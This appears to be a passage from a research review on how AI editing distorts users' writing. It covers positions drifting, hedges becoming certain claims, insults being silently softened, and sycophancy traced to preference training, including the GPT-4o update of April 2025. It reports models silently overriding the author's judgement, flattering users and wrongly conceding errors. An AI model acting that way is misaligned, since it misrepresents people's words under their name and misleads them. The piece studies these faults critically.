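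The shift also has a limit. This edit leaves an opinion of 0.6 unchanged, because $0.9\times0.6+0.06=0.6$. It pulls every other opinion towards 0.6, as if each person had one extra neighbour whose opinion stayed at 0.6. People's attachment to their starting opinions reduces the shift. If everyone gave their starting opinion a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the group would settle at about 0.418, a smaller shift than one edit produces.

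Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated all this for an imaginary group and did not observe anyone changing their mind. They assumed that writers accept every edit and that readers take every post at face value. They also treated the program's scores as opinions, so any confusion between style and position carries over into the result.

They also ran simulations on real networks of followers, the main one a part of Twitter with about 81,000 users. The users' opinions were random numbers, and the edits followed the pattern measured for Gemma 3 12B. When 60 per cent of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, up to 8.9 times as far as a single round of edits would have moved it. A ratio that high requires people who are easily influenced, and it can make the effect look large when the single-round shift is tiny.

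Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the model Grok adds context for readers, and found that the added context supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights. They traced the imbalance to a line in X's instructions directing Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary".

### From a stated position to an argument and back

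The Twitter and web texts in the analysis were all for or against something, so the scores from 0 to 1 are of little use for understanding people who are undecided. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) includes neutral positions. Its experiment involves no editing, but it shows what can happen to a position when a model processes it.

Liu and colleagues gave a model a statement, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that position. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 debate topics, with nine models.

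Their main measure is the share of cases in which the reader recovers the position that the writer received. If $T_{ii}$ is that share for position $i$, the preservation rate is the average over the five positions:

$$\text{SPR}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}T_{ii}.$$

Perfect transmission scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.2. No model scored above 0.7 with the ordinary prompts. The table compares GPT-5.4's results with those prompts to its results when it reasoned more before answering and had to check its work as an impartial reviewer would.

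| Position given to GPT-5.4 | Recovered, ordinary prompts | Recovered, with review and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Average | 59.3% | 77.5% |

Most of the loss came from moderate positions becoming strong ones. With the ordinary prompts, "agree" became "agree strongly" 78 per cent of the time. Neutral positions became opinions in 30 per cent of cases, and the changes that helped with moderate positions made this worse. Among the nine models, the share of neutral positions that became opinions ranged from 8 per cent for a small Gemma model to 69 per cent for GPT-3.5.

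A wrong answer could come from how GPT-5.4 wrote an argument or from how it classified it. To find out which, nine people read 100 of its arguments about the statement "The use of AI should be abandoned". When GPT-5.4 had to agree moderately, it wrote arguments for the wrong side. Most readers thought that all 20 of them disagreed with the statement, and one opens with "AI should not be abandoned". When it had to disagree moderately, people recognised the 20 arguments as moderate, but GPT-5.4 misclassified them as strong.

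People found an opinion in only five of the 20 neutral arguments, while GPT-5.4's answer differed from the human majority in 13. One of these 13 arguments said that abandoning AI might be "premature" but that using it without safeguards "would be reckless". People called this neutral and GPT-5.4 called it disagreement. Both answers are defensible, because someone who thinks that abandoning AI would be premature does, in a sense, disagree with abandoning it. With a less extreme statement, the two answers might have matched. On this one topic, at least, much of the apparent drift away from neutrality came from the model that read the text rather than the model that wrote it.

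### Towards neutrality or away from it?

These results seem to conflict with the user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who relied heavily on a model wrote neutral essays more often than people without one. That study used GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues also tested. They found that it turned 28 per cent of neutral positions into opinions and only about 1 per cent of opinions into neutral positions. The same model therefore appears to shift positions towards neutrality in one study and away from it in the other, which suggests that the task causes the difference.

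In the two-step experiment, the model is always given a position to defend. In the user study, participants were asked whether money leads to happiness, and they could pass the question to the model without giving their own opinion. Without a position to defend, the model can easily produce an essay that covers both sides. A neutral essay from the user study therefore need not mean that the model removed the writer's opinion, since the writer may never have told the model what it was.

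The two-step experiment can also detect a shift that the user study would miss. The user study sorted essays into for, against and neutral, so an essay that became more extreme would have stayed in the same category. The two-step experiment has five categories and counts that as a change. A fifth of its cases also start at neutral, where any drift must be towards an opinion.

Editing falls between these two tasks, because the text contains the writer's position but the model has to infer it. Edits of the student essays on self-driving cars shifted positions in both directions. One student listed four objections to the cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was "imperfect" and needed development and regulation, making the essay more one-sided. Another student opened with some excitement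 that the technology "is actually here". Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to expand the passage, ended it with the cars' "complex dual potential", which is closer to neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the edits as a general move towards supporting the cars, although Gemini's edit moved in the opposite direction.

The social media experiments also do not show whether polishing gives an undecided writer an opinion. That would be fairly easy to test, since the collection of web sentences includes some that earlier researchers labelled as taking neither side.

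## Does editing make claims sound more certain?

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "possibly" or "suggests", that limits how strongly a writer commits to a claim. If an edit removes a hedge, the text keeps its topic and position, but the author sounds more certain than they were.

### What a hedge does to a claim

If later research finds no effect, the headline "Being breastfed may make children behave better" could still be fair, but "Being breastfed makes children behave better" would be false. Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University asked participants to rate how strongly such headlines implied that one thing caused the other, as Fradera (2017) reports in *How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings are causal?* Plain causal headlines scored 75 or more out of 100. Headlines with "linked to" or "associated with" scored about 50, and those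 with "may", "might" or "could" scored about the same or lower. Deleting a word like "may" can therefore turn a moderate claim into a strong one.

Verbs and attributions also affect certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of these changes, includes a sentence saying that three in four participants "perceived" some advertisements to breach an advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the verb to "identified", which implies that the advertisements did breach it. Editing can also make numbers sound more exact. Kaliutau points out that a true value of 1.49 per cent fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but contradicts "exactly 1.5 percent".

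Some hedges weaken a claim more than others. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that doubt about whether a result was true made it sound much less certain, while doubt about a number made it sound only slightly less certain. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with how certain it sounded (0.55).

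### Five models and about 1,200 sentences

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase 397 sentences stating findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist might, and simplified the language of the X-ray sentences.

If $c$ is how certain a text sounds, the change made by a rewrite is

$$\delta=c(\text{rewrite})-c(\text{original}).$$

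Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero. It is the sum of an upward part, the share that sound more certain than the original, and a downward part, the share that sound less certain. If a model rewrites ten sentences and makes four more certain and two less certain, the distortion is 60 per cent, made up of 40 per cent upward and 20 per cent downward.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
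|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both the findings and the X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the findings, but raised it three times as often as it lowered it in the X-ray sentences. Llama raised and lowered certainty equally often in the findings, but lowered it more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences.

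Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter, because a finding's original certainty affects how much room it has to rise or fall. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain findings but lowered it in only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded confident. Gemini, for example, changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

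Differences between the prompts probably explain some of the differences between the columns. The prompt for paraphrasing findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original, which encouraged them to replace the hedges. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule. Belem and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models' training data may have included similar scientific claims in more confident wording but nothing about a particular patient.

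The news request is even further from ordinary editing because it requires a different genre. In one original sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could help amputation wounds to regrow. Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

### How reliable is the judge?

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether certainty had changed. It compared each original with its rewrite, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", and chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders. If its two answers favoured different texts, Belem and colleagues counted the pair as unchanged.

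As a check on the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, 20 pairs each. The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a typical person's answers correlated with the average of the other raters at 0.34. The judge therefore seems at least as good as one more human rater, although that is a low standard when people disagree so much.

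Low agreement makes the verdict on any single sentence unreliable. The direction of the results is more reliable, because random disagreements should largely cancel over hundreds of sentences. The percentages in the table are less reliable than the direction because they depend on how small a difference the judge treats as a change, and the correlation with human answers doesn't test that threshold. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" answers, distortion in the news rewrites fell from 44–75 per cent to 4.3–15.6 per cent. Most of the changes were therefore slight, though four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases.

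In a control test, Belem and colleagues had models write 100 paraphrases that were meant to keep the original certainty. The judge, using an earlier version of its instructions, still rated nine of them as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those paraphrases may really have changed, and the numbers are too small to establish a bias. But if all 13 were false alarms, a 13 per cent error rate would account for much of the distortion found in the simplified X-ray sentences and only a small part of that found in the news rewrites. The judge recognised 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones.

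An older program, trained on human ratings of certainty, detected changes in 25 to 36 per cent of the paraphrased findings, well below the judge's figures. By both measures, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in a row, and compared each version with the original. Nearly all the change in the scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but certainty kept rising in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20 per cent of those sentences after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew for any model.

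One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Over several paraphrases, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present". Each version is close to the one before it, so someone who compared only consecutive versions might not object to any of the changes.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the findings, so the models had more hedges to remove. Part of that difference arose because the researchers had chosen half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertainty. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary reports, which are mostly plain descriptions.

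### Settings, length and larger models

A model normally picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, but with greedy decoding it always picks the most likely one. Under greedy decoding, distortion in the scientific findings rose by 9 to 20 per cent across the models, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain. If random choices caused the distortion, it should have fallen. The most likely tokens apparently produce more certain wording than those sometimes picked by chance.

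Shortening explains some of the effect, since cutting words can remove hedges. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models made the claims sound more certain in about 45 to 55 per cent of cases.

Larger models did not solve the problem. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 per cent of the findings, compared with 74.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 per cent, slightly more than its nano version. It raised certainty in 15.1 per cent of the findings and lowered it in about twice as many, so the common tendency to make claims sound more certain does not hold for every model.

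In a test closer to what an academic does when polishing a paper, the five models rephrased or summarised 500 whole research abstracts, and the judge compared the certainty of each claim that appeared in both versions. It found changes in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Changes were less common than with single sentences, but a larger share of them were increases. Belem and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because they had not validated this version of the judge against human ratings.

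### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added up to three instructions to their requests to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news. The first two told the models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate (add unsupported content). The third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three instructions, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent in the paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent in the news rewrites.

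The first two instructions reduced the number of changes, but the remaining changes still tended to make claims sound more certain. Adding the third made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This would help someone studying the average of many rewrites, but it does little for a writer with one paragraph, because the model still changes the certainty of about four sentences in ten and the writer can no longer guess in which direction.

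The paraphrase request still told the models not to copy phrases, so a model had to express the certainty of "may" in other words. In an ordinary edit, the model can leave "may" in place, so the instruction to preserve certainty might work better there. Belem and colleagues did not test this.

### People also strengthen claims

Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people inflate around 30 per cent of scientific findings when they report them. Some of that research concerns causal claims drawn from observational studies, which can show that two things occur together but rarely that one causes the other. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues ranked such claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom,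 "might increase cancer risk" is higher and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was higher on the scale than anything in the original paper.

The same group repeated the count for journal press releases in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), and Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated it for later university press releases.

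| Source of the press releases | Press releases with a stronger causal claim | News stories with a stronger causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 39% |
| Leading journals, 2011 | 21% | 38% |
| UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 49% |

The scale makes finer distinctions than readers do. Adams and colleagues found that readers treat "associated with" and "might" much alike. According to Fradera, when they reanalysed the 2011 university data on that basis, only about a fifth of the articles were exaggerated.

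For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate the certainty of texts in 800 pairs, each containing a finding and a human-written news sentence or tweet about it. The news sentence or tweet was rated more certain than the finding in 33 per cent of the pairs, and the ratings differed in either direction in 60 per cent. But the annotators rated each text separately and often disagreed, so some of these differences are probably noise.

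The best comparison between people and models comes from Belem and colleagues, who used the same judge for both. It detected a change in 23.9 per cent of human-written news sentences about their 397 findings, against 44.3 to 75.3 per cent for the models. Their findings came from the same collection that Wührl and colleagues used, so the gap between 23.9 and 60 per cent shows how much the result depends on the method of measurement. For that reason, 30 per cent in one study and 75 per cent in another don't show that models are two and a half times as bad as people. Even with the same judge, the comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists could draw on more than one sentence and weren't following the models' instructions.

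People sometimes make claims sound less certain when they edit AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at passages that clinicians had replaced in medical notes drafted by AI. The clinicians added hedging to 4,803 passages that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. This doesn't show that the drafts were overconfident, since a clinician may also hedge out of caution or because they know something the draft left out.

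### Hardened claims and softened insults in one edit

It may seem odd that a model would make one part of a text milder and another part surer. An invented example shows how the two fit together. A resident writes:

> I think this may be the stupidest plan the council has ever had, and it could close the library.

An edited version might read:

> The council's plan is ill-advised and will close the library.

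The edit softens "the stupidest plan the council has ever had" to "ill-advised". It also removes "I think" and "may", so the milder judgement sounds more certain and a possible closure becomes a definite one. Criticism can become less harsh without becoming less certain. Both changes also make the text more impersonal, because "stupidest" and "I think" remind the reader that a particular person is speaking. A formal report would probably contain neither.

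Strong statements can also lose certainty in an edit, as when gpt-5-mini changed "will be" to "likely to be" in a student essay. People often state insults without hedging. A model that moves every sentence toward the same moderately confident, polite style would therefore weaken many insults and strengthen many tentative claims.

The content of the claim also matters. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other, and asked models to summarise them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in 66.7 per cent of the documents it would disagree with, 32 percentage points less often than in the matching documents it would accept. In a second test, which used real posts containing health misinformation, the most common fault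 was weakening the claim's certainty. Summaries aren't edits, but the result suggests that a model editing a page could make a cautious remark about sleep sound more certain and a false claim about vaccines sound less certain.

Models' disagreement with the content doesn't seem to explain the ordinary cases. Belem and colleagues prompted the models for their beliefs about each scientific finding and found no meaningful link between those beliefs and the changes in certainty. The two results are compatible if a model's beliefs matter mainly when a text contradicts a strong one. Few of the scientific findings would have done so. None of these experiments measured insults and certainty in the same texts, so it is unknown how often one edit changes both.

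## Is this sycophancy, and what in training could cause it?

Making an insult polite probably isn't sycophancy, although people often call it that and it can make a chat model seem eager to please. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and someone who wrote an insult on purpose presumably wanted to keep it.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of sycophancy. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, even though the model gives the right answer when no one suggests a wrong one. Sycophantic praise means exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, the reply "You're brilliant, it's 5" contains both kinds, while "You're brilliant, but it's 6" contains only praise.

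The two kinds seem to depend on different processes inside the model. As a model works through a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations for responses that showed a behaviour, then subtracted the average for responses that didn't:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{present}}-\bar h_{\text{absent}}.$$

The result $w$ is a direction that represents the behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement was nearly identical to the one for agreeing with a correct claim (a cosine of 0.99). By layer 25 the two were nearly perpendicular (0.07). The direction for praise stayed separate from both throughout. Adding one of these directions to the model's activations as it answered made the corresponding behaviour more common and barely changed the others.

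Most of these tests used arithmetic and simple facts, and Vennemeyer and colleagues don't claim that agreement and praise are the only kinds of sycophancy. Still, the result suggests that a developer could train a model to stop flattering people without changing how often it agrees with their mistakes. A low score on either kind of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about how a model edits.

Agreement is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, a model that leaves a sentence unchanged because the writer wants it that way is not necessarily being sycophantic.

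### Feedback on a user's own text

In the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematical solutions, and on arguments and poems written by language models. They then repeated the request for the same texts with an added sentence such as "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants were more positive about texts that users said they liked or had written, and more negative about texts that users said they disliked.

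The assistants also backed down when users challenged them. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

The tendency has persisted through several generations of models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the feedback test with GPT-5.4-mini. Excluding ties, the comments became more positive in 94.7 per cent of cases after "I really like", 79.5 per cent after "I wrote" and 2.2 per cent after "I really dislike". The remark "I did not write" made little difference, at 45.6 per cent.

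All of this concerns comments about a text, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to edits. A sycophantic model would tell someone who likes their draft that it needs little work, and should then change very little. One would expect over-editing from a model that rates the draft poorly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

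The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

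This is the clearest public example of users' approval apparently making a model more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The example is a poor match for softening, because a model that fuels anger might be expected to make a furious email harsher. OpenAI's account doesn't mention how the updated model edited people's writing.

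### Praise where there is no answer key

In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers measured how much praise exceeds what a person has earned. If $P$ is the amount of praise in a reply and $W$ is the amount warranted, the excess is

$$X=\max(0,\,P-W).$$

A better contribution warrants more enthusiasm, but the same contribution warrants less when it comes from someone expected to be more able. For example, enthusiasm about a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

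Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 per cent of its responses on moral reasoning, 1.3 per cent on economics and 0.3 per cent on chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 per cent of its responses on moral reasoning. Claude described the meaningless statement "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality".

The exact percentages depend on which praise counts as excessive, and people judge that differently. Two teachers with decades of experience agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and less well with the researchers (0.45 on average). The measure also adds up praise sentence by sentence, so longer replies to moral questions could account for some of the gap. But the gap, 42 per cent against less than 1, is too large for either problem to explain. Like moral questions, most prose has no answer key, so asking for comments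 on an essay probably leads to more flattery than asking for a calculation to be checked.

### Does it matter whether users notice?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win someone's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive the behaviour. Where that evidence is missing, they recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias". The objection is fair for tests in which one model scores another. It is also relevant to softening, because calling an edit an attempt to please assumes a cause that nobody has observed.

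Naveed and Fain partly answer the objection by letting people use the assistants. They used hidden instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini one of three personas, or none. The "objective" persona put accuracy before agreement, the mildly sycophantic one started with validation and criticised gently, and the strongly sycophantic one was told never to say the user was wrong.

In their writing study, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice and revised the email themselves. The assistant had instructions not to rewrite anything. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona had given the feedback.

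| Feedback from | Words added, on average | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Objective persona | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| No persona | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic persona | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic persona | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People added significantly more words after objective feedback than after mildly sycophantic feedback. The share of the text they changed did not differ reliably, and neither did the final quality after Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first draft. The confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points from the no-persona group, but a short email leaves little room to improve.

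In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants and rated them. They gave the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any other version. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a great deal. The instructions changed warmth and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective persona's manner rather than its disagreement. Either way, training on such ratings would push a model away from blunt criticism.

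Both emails were complaints, so the drafts could also show whether gentle feedback leads people to soften a complaint themselves. Naveed and Fain measured length, quality and the amount of revision, but not how strong the complaints were.

### An edit that overrides the user

Silent softening differs from sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops its own answer and adopts the user's. When a model softens "your work is careless" without telling the user, it replaces the user's judgement with its own, milder one, which then goes out under the user's name. The model could instead say that the sentence seems harsh and offer an alternative, so that the user could respond to the disagreement.

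The behaviour is neither agreement nor praise, and calling it sycophancy confuses two opposite failures. But both could have the same cause. If people tend to approve of polished text, a model trained on their approval may learn to polish everything, even sentences that a particular user wanted to keep rough.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example responses. Then people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict which response they would choose. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. Some developers replace some human judgements with automated ones, or train directly on the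 comparisons without a separate reward model.

Sharma and colleagues examined what such comparisons reward. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic collection and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted this formula:

$$p(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

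Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that people seem to give to that feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

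A preference that small can still matter a great deal. Suppose that people choose the politer of two otherwise equal edits 56 times in 100. Since $\sigma(0.24)\approx0.56$, the polite edit earns 0.24 more reward. Reinforcement learning typically balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of producing response $y$, the best possible balance is

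$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the polite edit rise by a factor of $e^{2.4}\approx11$. A model that softened half of the insults before training would soften about 92 per cent of them afterwards, even though people only slightly preferred the softer versions.

The measured effects are smaller because real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same Anthropic collection and two newer ones. In the Anthropic collection, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement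 appeared where agreement was appropriate. The preference also seems to depend a lot on who does the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Automated judges could create a similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on them for 1,000 steps. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained on rules that suppressed the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted the rate in both directions. They did not test edits, but a judge that rewards social harmony would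 probably score "could benefit from further attention" above "is lazy".

### Four possible causes of softening

A model might soften text because polished prose wins the user's approval. In the Anthropic collection, paid workers chose between responses as if they had written the requests themselves. A worker judging an edited email has never met the colleague it is addressed to, and isn't affected if an insult disappears. Given a clean version and a rough one, the worker sees the clean one as better work. Many such comparisons would train the reward model to score polished text higher.

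The model might instead be editing for an imagined reader. A rater who sees an angry email may imagine receiving it, or imagine a manager reading it later, and reward the version they would prefer to receive. The model would then learn to protect the reader even when that works against the writer.

Safety training is a more specific possible cause. Developers train models not to produce slurs and abuse, and a reward model may penalise a slur even if it was in the original text. A chat model that regenerates the whole text must produce an offensive word again to keep it, which its training discouraged.

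The model may also have learned the wrong task. Editing examples in the training data may mostly pair a weak draft with a much better version, and raters then choose the better of two results. If nothing penalizes changes to sentences that were already fine, the model can learn that "edit this" means "produce the best text you can". *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) uses a reward that penalizes unnecessary changes when a model repairs program code.

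Each of these causes should leave a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Softening should be strongest when | Softening should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | The user seems to want a polished result | The user says they like the draft as it is |
| An imagined reader | The text is for someone it could hurt | Nobody else will read the text |
| Avoidance of offensive words | The text contains slurs or swearing | An equally severe insult uses clean language |
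| "Edit" understood as "produce the best text" | The request is open-ended | The request allows only specific corrections |

Several causes could be at work in the same edit. Two of them, sycophancy and a learned standard for the "best" text, are particularly hard to tell apart because the model may have learned that standard from the raters whose approval shaped it. They differ in whether the model is responding to the person it is working for.

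### Models before and after training

The closest comparison of models before and after this training concerns fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, complete published stories from their beginnings. The versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the final model, which had also trained on tasks with checkable answers. A program assigned one emotion to each sentence.

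| Sentences in continuations of *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 20% | about 47% | about 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | about 21% | about 33% | about 13% |
| Neutral | about 29% | about 13% | about 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model wrote less than half as much. Sadness and warmth changed much less after supervised fine-tuning, so training did not reduce all emotions equally. Three other model families also wrote less conflict, surprise and curiosity after training. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, their combined share fell from 68.4 to 35.3 per cent.

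Measurements of style suggest that preference training is not the only cause of these changes. On a scale of distance from the human authors' style, the base model scored 0.25, the model after supervised fine-tuning 0.41 and the model after preference training 0.53. The final stage, after preference training, added nothing. More than half of the shift therefore happened before preference training. Part of that early shift may come from a change in the prompts, since the base model received only the story and the others received it as a chat request.

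Li and colleagues say they can't identify which training data or rewards caused the changes. Continuing a story also differs from editing one, because an editing model is given the author's own angry sentence. The experiment makes it more plausible that training causes softening, but doesn't show that it does.

Perez and colleagues studied repeated rewriting, which is closer to editing, and found that toxicity fell even in base models, the versions from before chat training. Most writing isn't abusive, so a base model that replaces an insult with a likely phrase will usually choose something milder. Training on preferences may strengthen a tendency the model already had.

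### What reward models score highly

*SteerRM* (2026) tested a reward model directly by adding minor politeness markers to the worse response in each pair. The model picked the better response 65.5 per cent of the time before the change and 61.0 per cent after it, so politeness alone made it favour some worse answers. The effect is modest, but the calculation above shows why a modest difference in reward can matter.

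*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models for several other biases, including a preference for many vague claims over a few specific ones. Rewarding vagueness would favour edits that turn a definite accusation into a remark about room for improvement. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines reward models' biases against African American Language and finds that this dialect is rare in public preference data. That could help explain why models standardise informal or dialect writing even when it contains nothing rude.

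These tests cover answers to users, not edits of their writing. A much more direct test would compare a faithful edit of an insulting message with a softened one.

### How well does each explanation fit?

The strongest evidence for the approval explanation comes from Röttger and colleagues. They trained reward models on the reactions of writers in their study and reduced the distortions that the writers objected to, but users then accepted the text less often. A company that trains for acceptance could therefore unintentionally bring the distortions back. The approval explanation accounts less well for changes of position. Someone who opposes a policy has no obvious reason to approve of an edit that supports it, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the bias that models added to social media posts correlated moderately with the models' own stated opinions.

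If models soften text because they imagine someone reading it, that would explain why the single angry post in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment mostly kept its anger until the model wrote a version for a human reader. The idea doesn't easily explain why models also expand contractions and add commas in personal stories that aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

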